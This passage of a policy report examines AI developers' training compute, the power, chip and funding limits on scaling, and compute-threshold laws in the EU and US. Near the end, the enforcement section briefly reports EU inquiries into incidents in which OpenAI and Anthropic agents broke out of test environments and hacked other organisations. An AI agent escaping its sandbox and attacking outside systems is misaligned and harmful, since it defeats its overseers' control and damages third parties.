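| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 12 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 15 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 24 |

No developer would stop all its other work for one training run, and its chips may be in many places. But even with a tenth of its capacity, each of the five could finish within eight months. The uncertainty in the estimates hardly affects that conclusion, although it makes the order of the first few developers unreliable. The table leaves out Chinese developers and governments, so others may also be able to do it.

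Compute data also show reasonably well how fast the industry is expanding. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Outsiders can partly check these figures against chip makers' sales, but they cannot verify most of the recent figures for training compute.

Neither capacity nor training compute can show whether a particular model can write working malware or help someone make a weapon. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls compute a "crude proxy" for capability and an even cruder one for risk. It recommends using compute to select models for closer examination, then testing those models to decide which precautions are necessary. The GPT-5 case is compatible with that approach if both models are selected, but comparing their compute would still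 not reliably show which one was more dangerous.

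## Do chips and electricity limit how far AI can advance?

Several developers could repeat the largest known training run within months. Four things could limit how far they can go beyond it: the electricity they can bring to a site, the chips and memory factories can make, the money investors will spend, and the time a training run can usefully take.

### A forecast for 2030, and what developers have built since

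Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. It concluded that such a run would probably be feasible, and that power would become scarce first, followed by chips.

| Possible limit in 2030 | Estimated supply | Largest run it would allow (FLOP) |
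|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays in the computation | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for the 2030 run by scaling up from a 2024 run. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

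A later forecast, *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) produced with Epoch AI, is somewhat higher. The largest training runs at the time each drew 100 to 150 MW at peak, according to S&P Global. If the trend continued, they would need 4 to 16 GW by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025).

Developers have so far built large sites quickly enough to keep such runs possible. The record for a single AI site rose from 237 MW of IT capacity in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026, and Epoch AI finds it has doubled about every ten months. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site at 1,037 MW in November. Developers therefore reached the bottom of the range for one campus about three years early.

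The top of the range is much further off. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. At that rate, capacity would double every 17 months, much more slowly than it has recently. The slowdown may not be real. Epoch AI lists a site only once construction has started, and Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build a gigawatt site in two years or less. Even at the slower rate, one campus would reach 6 GW around the start of 2030.

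Total capacity has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. Its 2024 analysis, which it called conservative, expected American AI data centres to have about 30 GW by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI capacity worldwide had reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025. If half of that was in the United States, as Epoch AI assumed in its work with EPRI, American capacity was already about 15 GW, half the amount expected for 2030.

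Known training runs have not grown to match the largest sites. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a dashboard built on Epoch AI's database, still listed the largest run at just over 100 MW in August 2026, a tenth of what the biggest site can supply. Developers may well have done larger runs without disclosing them, but there is no sign that the size of sites was limiting training. New Carlisle could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, so the forecast for 2030 requires a further hundredfold increase, or about 3.2-fold a year for four years.

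### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor running. Joining the two requires a specialised process called advanced packaging. In 2024, Epoch AI identified packaging and memory as the bottlenecks in chip production. Making the processors was less of a problem, because the two million H100s expected that year would use only about 5 per cent of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chip. New packaging plants need complex equipment and trained staff, so Epoch AI expected chip output to grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year.

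The computing power of chips sold has grown faster than that, 2.5-fold a year, partly because each chip has become faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026. They had as much computing power as two million H100s, or all the H100s expected to ship in 2024.

Chip supply is probably limiting some buyers. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to process them. This suggests a shortage of working data centres, but it doesn't show whether chips or electricity is scarcer.

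In China, chips are the tighter limit. The analyst Rui Ma toured the country's AI hubs and found that people there consider energy a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). But Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Horinger had 150 MW of IT power capacity in February 2026, about 16 per cent of Colossus 2's, so it provides less than half as much computing per megawatt.

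### Money

Investors have been willing to pay for all this so far. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion this year on computing clusters, or 2 per cent of US GDP, and puts worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion. *The AI Power Surge*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, modelled cumulative spending of up to $2.35 trillion by 2030 in its most aggressive scenario. At this year's rate, the world would spend that much in less than two and a half years, although the CSIS figure covers only generative AI.

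Money probably does not limit AI's progress yet, but spending cannot keep growing at the current rate for long. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year. Two more years of such growth would raise its annual rate of spending from $40 billion to $640 billion, almost as much as the biggest technology companies are spending together this year. Its revenue would have to grow about as fast, or investors would have to cover a large shortfall.

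The largest training sites would also be expensive for any single company. Epoch AI uses a rough figure of $30 billion per gigawatt for building a data centre, so a 6 GW site would cost $180 billion and a 16 GW site $480 billion. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an earlier Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 9 GW and cost $200 billion. A company could spread the cost over several years and use the site for inference after training, but it would need to believe that the models would earn the money back.

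### How long a training run can usefully take

A developer short of chips or power could train for longer instead. The trouble is that it commits itself to the methods and hardware available when the run begins, while a competitor that starts later can use better ones. If methods and hardware together improve by a factor of g each year, a run of L years that ends on a fixed date is worth

L × g^(−L)

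in units of up-to-date computing. This is greatest when L = 1 / ln(g), which is about 11 months if g is 3, under 7 months if g is 6 and about 5 months if g is 10. The formula is only a rough guide, because developers can adopt some improvements during a run.

Epoch AI expected training runs to last two to nine months, and probably no more than six unless progress slowed. Llama 3.1 took 72 days and GPT-4 reportedly took about 100. Extending a run from 100 days to six months would give a developer only 1.8 times the compute from the same chips. Limits on training time therefore already mean that developers need more chips and power for each large increase in compute.

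Training runs also face a physical limit, because each update to a model's weights has to finish before the next can start. Epoch AI considered data centres spread along an 11,000 km fibre loop, where signal delays would add 110 milliseconds to every update. A 300-day run could then make about 240 million updates. If each used 60 million tokens, the largest efficient run would be about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, or 300 times the forecast for 2030.

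### Does electricity hold back AI data centres?

Those who think electricity is the main constraint point to building times. A new AI data centre takes one year to build, while the infrastructure to power it can take up to a decade, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* argues that the difficulty in the United States is connecting so many new sites to the grid, rather than a lack of energy.

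*US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the US grid gains only about 15 GW a year of capacity that operators can rely on at peak times, while new data centres add 21 GW of demand in 2026. The paper comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry. In its model, spare capacity after required reserves falls below zero by 2027. Gas turbines and the transformers that connect power plants to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. In an auction for 2027–28, PJM, the largest US grid operator, secured a reserve margin of 14.4 per cent against a target of 20 per cent.

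According to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, nearly half of the 12 GW of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation because of a shortage of electrical equipment. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, trace a widely repeated version of this claim to a market-research firm that found only 5 of 12 GW under construction. They say that two companies alone are building more than that, and that most of the supposedly delayed projects never had the financing or equipment to open in 2026. Over six months, their forecast for the end of the year changed by about 1 per cent for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5 per cent for leased sites.

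The critics work for SemiAnalysis, so they have a commercial interest in defending its forecasts, and outsiders cannot check the model that produces those forecasts. But their criticism is persuasive. Counts of announced projects, like connection queues, can include projects that will never be built. SemiAnalysis considers 311 of the 410 GW of connection requests pending in Texas in April to be phantom demand.

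One SemiAnalysis report describes a grid that is running out of capacity, and the other describes a construction boom that is mostly on schedule. Both can be true if developers can get power without waiting for the grid. They can do so in large part because power is cheap relative to chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips in a frontier data centre cost about ten times as much as its power.

By a rough calculation, a developer with chips ready to install should be willing to pay triple for electricity rather than wait three months for a cheaper supply. A 1 GW site that costs $30 billion and lasts five years loses $6 billion of its value each year. Its electricity would cost about $760 million a year at full load, at the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI used in 2024. Tripling that price would add about $1.5 billion a year, which is as much as the site loses by standing idle for three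 months.

This argument is stronger for a single developer than for the industry as a whole. One company can get turbines sooner by bidding more, but factories need time to make more of them. Epoch AI notes that two of the three largest turbine makers plan to produce more than 200 GW between them by 2030. But only about 20 to 40 per cent of these firms' revenue comes from the United States, and grid planners count on only about 80 per cent of a gas plant's capacity at peak times. At those rates, the country would get 32 to 64 GW of dependable capacity for all uses, while Epoch AI assumes that AI alone may need 100 GW. AI companies would have to outbid other buyers, persuade manufacturers to expand, or use something other than large turbines.

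The record of individual projects supports Epoch AI's prediction that power would delay construction by months rather than years, with at least one serious exception. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, grew from about 0.3 GW in April to 0.8 GW in November. Microsoft's Fairwater is now due about eight months after the September 2027 completion date forecast in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, although the reason may have nothing to do with power. Some delays clearly have other causes. A New Jersey developer promised the cloud company Nebius a 50 MW building in four months but took 10 or 11, because suppliers delivered late and installation took longer than planned.

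The exception is a 1,750 MW Stargate campus in New Mexico. Its developers planned to burn gas on site, but state officials doubted that the turbines would stay within their pollution limits. The developers switched to fuel cells in April 2026, which solved the pollution problem, but the campus still needed a new pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle still told investors in June that the campus would be ready in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI expects completion in 2028, while Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect no power there before 2029.

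Electricity therefore constrains where and when companies build, and the constraint is occasionally severe. The evidence to date does not show that it has capped how much they build nationwide. That could change if the shortfall after 2027 is as large as SemiAnalysis forecasts and on-site power grows more slowly than the firm expects.

### Generating, saving and shifting power

On-site generation is the main alternative to grid power. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect it to power well over half of new US data centres from 2028. It has become more practical partly because AI companies now tolerate more downtime. Running a site 99.999 per cent of the time allows about five minutes of failure a year, which is very expensive to guarantee with a single private power plant. Many of Meta's AI sites aim for 99 per cent, or about 88 hours of failure a year, and have no backup generators. Meta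 has designed its Ohio campus never to connect to the PJM grid.

The existing grid can supply more data centres if they cut their use when demand peaks. Operators build grids for the few hours of highest demand, so there is spare capacity most of the time. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* cites a Duke University study for the claim that the existing US system could power massive additions of data centres. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the grid could take 76 GW of new demand if data centres cut their annual use by 0.25 per cent, mostly through partial reductions spread over about 85 hours. Google has agreed to make such cuts in Indiana and Tennessee. Nobody has tried this on a scale close to 76 GW, and technology companies opposed a proposal by the grid operator PJM that could have made the cuts compulsory.

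More efficient chips also allow more computing from the same power supply. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40 per cent a year. Its data on the largest sites are consistent with this estimate. Their record computing capacity has doubled every seven months and their record power capacity every ten, which means they have grown 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year. This implies that computing per megawatt rose by about 43 per cent a year.

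### Training one model at several sites

A developer that cannot get enough power in one place can split a training run among several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed training" only for runs that one organisation coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised training" for runs with many independent contributors. Other writers, including Epoch AI, often call both decentralised.

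In the usual method of training a model across several sites, each site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. The sites then combine their results and make the same update to every copy. Epoch AI calculates that each exchange for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds through a single high-end network switch. It expects connections between sites to carry 4 to 20 petabits per second by 2030, which would cut the exchange to less than a tenth of a second.

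Companies already train models across several data centres. Google did so for its first Gemini Ultra model, although nobody outside the company knows how far apart the sites were. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the founder of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres with fibre. That is about a third of the cost of building a 1 GW site, and the connections can serve many training runs. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, but predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

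Training over the public internet is much harder. A typical home connection can upload about 60 megabits per second, so a single exchange for the 16-trillion-parameter model would take 49 days. Researchers can compress the data and exchange it less often. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that such projects are growing about 20-fold a year and could technically reach frontier scale, but Epoch AI, which published it, thinks they are unlikely to gather that much compute this decade.

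### Would less compute mean less capable AI?

A limit on compute would slow AI progress but not necessarily stop it, because developers also improve their methods. By the capability formula of Ho and colleagues, which gives a rough estimate, fivefold annual growth in training compute adds 0.27 points of progress a year and better methods add 0.30. Progress would slow by about a quarter if compute only doubled each year and methods improved as before, and by about half if compute stopped growing. The true effect would probably be larger, since developers also need compute to find and test better methods.

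For years, some writers have expected growth to slow. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the infrastructure for GPT-6 might take four years to assemble, limiting the increase in chips to tenfold over that time. Construction has gone faster. At the pace Epoch AI has measured, the computing capacity of the largest site grows tenfold in about two years, although part of this comes from better chips. GPT-5 probably did use less training compute than its predecessor, but the reason was a change in training methods.

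Epoch AI doubts that electricity will substantially slow American developers before 2030, and thinks their willingness to spend matters more. This view seems better supported for the next year or two, because most of the sites that matter for that period are already under construction. It is much less certain for 2029 and 2030, because continued growth would then require individual projects costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

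A shortage of chips or electricity may affect the use of AI before it affects the largest training runs. The largest runs of 2025 drew 100 to 150 MW each, about half a per cent of the world's AI capacity at the end of that year. A developer short of compute could protect its next training run by raising prices or limiting what customers can do. It could also get more out of the chips it has. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

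## Which laws depend on training compute, and do they catch the right models?

Several laws set a training compute threshold above which AI models or their developers must meet extra safety duties. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may have to notify a regulator, test the model or publish its safety plans. None of these laws prohibits exceeding the threshold.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
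|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | In force, enforceable since August |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety information, report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents to the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
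| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations for a model, 10²⁰ per second for a cluster | Report to the Department of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |

### The European Union's two thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and classes such a model as posing systemic risk. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under one of the Act's recitals, the compute total includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before release. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still lists the original 10²⁵ threshold.

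The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a lower threshold to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model meets the test if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Chinchilla, from 2022, used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and would have qualified. As quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the guidelines exclude a model that can only transcribe speech, even if it exceeds the threshold. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models must document them, summarise their training data and have a copyright policy.

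According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the higher threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers allocate chips to a large run well in advance, the notice can be due before training starts. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it must publish a list of all systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

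A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider. The Commission generally presumes that it has if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the company cannot be expected to know or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold. For a systemic-risk model that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the cutoff is therefore 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the company knows the original figure and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it does not.

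The modifier's duties depend on the original model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the modifier of an ordinary model must document only its own changes, while the modifier of a systemic-risk model takes on every systemic-risk duty.

The one-third threshold looks too high to catch reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks that the extra training that turned GPT-4o into o1 took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. A company that did the same to another developer's model would stay well below the threshold, even though the model would become far more capable. The Commission can still find a "significant change" case by case, but it would first have to learn about the modification.

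### The American thresholds

Executive Order 14110 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It required developers to notify the government of large training runs, report how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

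The cluster threshold applied to anyone who owned enough hardware in one place, whether they used it for training or for answering customers' queries. Amazon's New Carlisle site has the capacity of about 700,000 H100s, which would exceed the threshold roughly sevenfold. The three remaining laws have no equivalent, so they don't require a report until someone plans or trains a model.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, also began with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how the legislature later required that the compute also cost more than $100 million. It also added a separate category for models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

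A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but lighter duties. Compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications counts toward the threshold. Any developer of a model above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

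SB 53 doesn't require developers to report their training compute, so California has no direct way to discover that a lesser-known developer has crossed the threshold. This matters little for the biggest companies, which everyone assumes are covered.

New York's RAISE Act will apply to developers with the same combination of compute and revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

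### How many models do the thresholds catch?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed the European and American compute thresholds. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They also assumed that the share spent on training released models would be 40 per cent in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They divided that training compute among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 per cent of training compute went to models that used at least a tenth as much as the largest.

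| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast cannot yet be tested against later counts. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might, but none from 2026. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. Outside estimates have added Grok 4, and probably Claude Opus 4, to the models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

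The forecast's assumed growth rate has held up so far. It comes mainly from an analysis that expected the world's stock of AI computing to grow 2.25-fold a year, and Epoch AI's recent estimate for computing capacity is 2.6-fold a year. The split between training and other uses is harder to check because developers rarely publish it.

The number of models with legal duties will differ from these totals. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU does not regulate models released only in China, for example, and that image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. The totals could also be too low, because their database leaves out less notable models and companies that modify a model may acquire duties of their own. At the lower European threshold of 10²³, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models in 2025, with another 126 possible, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed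 a general purpose AI model or not*.

As the list of models grows, supervising them will take more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be about one person for each of the 165 models in the median forecast for 2028.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If set at a tenth of that run's compute, it would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. The largest known run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would now be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would fall below it.

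The moving threshold would keep a regulator's workload steady, but it would make planning harder for developers. They might not be able to tell whether a model qualified without knowing what their competitors had trained, which the leading developers no longer publish. A regulator could avoid this problem by collecting compute figures confidentially and announcing a new threshold once a year. A single run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would also lift the threshold to 5 × 10²⁶ and exempt almost every known model, although those models would be no safer than before.

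### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, because they have to decide how large the model will be, how much data to train it on and how many chips to reserve. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until training is at least partly complete, or count its users until people have access to it. Heim and Koessler consider this early warning one of the main reasons to use compute as an initial filter.

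Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s costs roughly $10 million to $20 million at 40 per cent utilisation and the rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assumed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs ten times as much. Cloud providers can also check how much chip time a customer used without learning how the model works.

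Heim and Koessler want the filter to give regulators a view of potentially dangerous models and make companies investigate the risks. They would allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, as long as a developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. The EU's rules mostly follow this approach, since a provider whose model is above the threshold has to evaluate it and may contest its classification.

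Training compute could matter even where no statute mentions it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts might treat a very large training run as evidence that a developer should have foreseen harm.

### Does the filter still work?

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler answer that a compute threshold only has to select models for a closer look, and that other laws can deal with specialised models that need little compute. Their answer is convincing for harmless large models, which an evaluation can clear, but weaker for dangerous small ones, which the threshold doesn't select for evaluation. The Commission's power to designate models helps with these only if somebody notices the danger.

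As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer could now match GPT-4's original performance with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU's systemic-risk threshold. That is a reason to lower the threshold, but Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise it, since falling costs bring more small developers into scope and experience may show that models of a given size are fairly safe.

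The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. A model no better than GPT-4 was in 2023 is no longer among them, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Raising it makes sense if the largest risks come from abilities that no earlier model had, but would be a mistake if older abilities become more dangerous as more people acquire them.

Reasoning training is a more serious difficulty, because adjusting the threshold may not solve it. The law counts an operation used for reasoning training the same as one used for pre-training, even though it can add far more capability. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed leaving fine-tuning out of the count, because it usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training and at most about 14 per cent. Reinforcement learning has since grown, so the European and Californian rules, which count fine-tuning, are better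 suited to current methods. As developers use more compute for reasoning training, more models will cross the threshold.

No training threshold counts the longer thinking time or added tools that can make a model more capable after its release. Regulators can respond with duties that continue after release, such as monitoring and incident reports. They can still use compute to identify which developers should have those duties.

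Distillation can take a capable model below the threshold if the count leaves out the teacher's compute. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but that may be a small part of the teacher's total. Epoch AI adds that current rules miss the compute used for reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered students of a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. That seems better than adding the teacher's full compute to every student's count, since it would exempt cheap experiments.

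Developers might also try to game the threshold. Heim and Koessler think this is difficult, because using less compute normally makes a model less capable and therefore less risky. Distillation and reasoning training weaken that argument, since they can save compute without losing much capability. Developers could also choose a counting method that gives a lower total. The three methods of counting DeepSeek-V3's operations differed by about a quarter. With a similar gap, another run could count as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the simplest method and 1.1 × 10²⁵ by the fullest. For a model close to the threshold, the choice of method therefore decides whether it exceeds it. Heim and Koessler say that such details are not critical because frontier compute grows so fast, which is right for developers far above the threshold.

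The thresholds still identify the companies at the frontier reasonably well. Each of the five leading American developers has enough chips to pass 10²⁶ FLOP in a few days, and competition gives them little reason to stay below it. Thresholds are much less reliable for deciding which of a company's models needs the most attention, or for finding a small developer that has built on another developer's work.

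### Other ways to select models and developers

The EU already has a fallback that uses more than compute. When the Commission considers designating a model, it must apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the model's kinds of input and output. The Commission may also consider how many businesses and individuals use the model, how autonomously it acts and which tools it can use. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

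Annex XIII allows officials to infer compute from the cost, duration or energy consumption of training. Energy consumption would be useful if a developer's FLOP count were missing or doubtful, but the energy needed for the same amount of compute depends on the hardware. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about 9.7 GWh on H100s and 5.6 GWh on the newer chip in the earlier example. A fixed limit of 9.7 GWh would therefore let a developer with the newer chips perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

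| Trigger | When it becomes known | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Small dangerous models, tools added later |
| Revenue | After the financial year | Well-funded developers with few sales |
| Number of users | After release | Models that a company uses only internally |
| Measured capabilities | During or after training | Skills that the tests fail to bring out |
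| Research spending | In budgets and annual accounts | Small developers that build on others' models |

A revenue threshold is easy to check and keeps small companies out of scope. On its own, it would cover many firms that train no advanced models, so California and New York combine it with a compute threshold. But a start-up could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sold anything, and in California it would not face the heavier duties.

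A fault in a model with more users could affect more people, so user numbers are useful for protecting consumers and limiting misinformation. They are little help in judging a model that its developer keeps for its own research. A draft AI law written by a group of Chinese scholars in 2024 would identify important models by their compute, parameters or scale of use.

Measured capabilities come closest to what a safety regulator wants to know. Heim and Koessler accept that capabilities are a better proxy for risk than compute, but consider them too hard to measure to be the first filter. A regulator could sensibly use compute to decide which developers must run tests, and the results to decide what happens next. It could also require tests of smaller models whose developers used a powerful teacher model or extensive reasoning training.

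A threshold based on research spending would apply to the company instead of the model. Epoch AI suggests regulating companies to avoid arguments about which kinds of compute to count. Research spending would include the cost of discarded experiments, teacher models and reward models, which a single model's compute total leaves out. But officials would need common accounting rules, because a large company could assign the cost of AI research to a cloud or advertising division.

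### Proposals to change the European figure

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by delegated act, without reopening the whole Act. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the classification. At the time, the Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. That November, CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Commission's package of amendments to EU digital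 law did not raise the "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025).

By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change. The AI Act amendments that took effect on 27 July delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that they did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

Moving the threshold to 10²⁶ would match the American laws and, on Kumar and Manning's median forecast, halve the number of models covered by the end of 2028. It would also exempt developers whose models fall just below the frontier, some of which may be easier to misuse because anyone can download them. A compromise would be to keep the notification duty at 10²⁵, so that the Commission still knows who is approaching the frontier, and begin the more expensive duties at a higher threshold.

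### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a provider to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

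The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The office sent one set to developers of advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Neither set focused on how developers count their compute.

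In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, though possibly not until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

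Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’* reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would take effect if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On either view, the compute threshold can give regulators early notice, because a developer might have to notify the Commission of a planned model months before release. But the developer might owe the Commission few other duties while the model stayed in the laboratory, so regulators may not have the power to act on that notice until much later.

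## What must data centres report about their electricity use?

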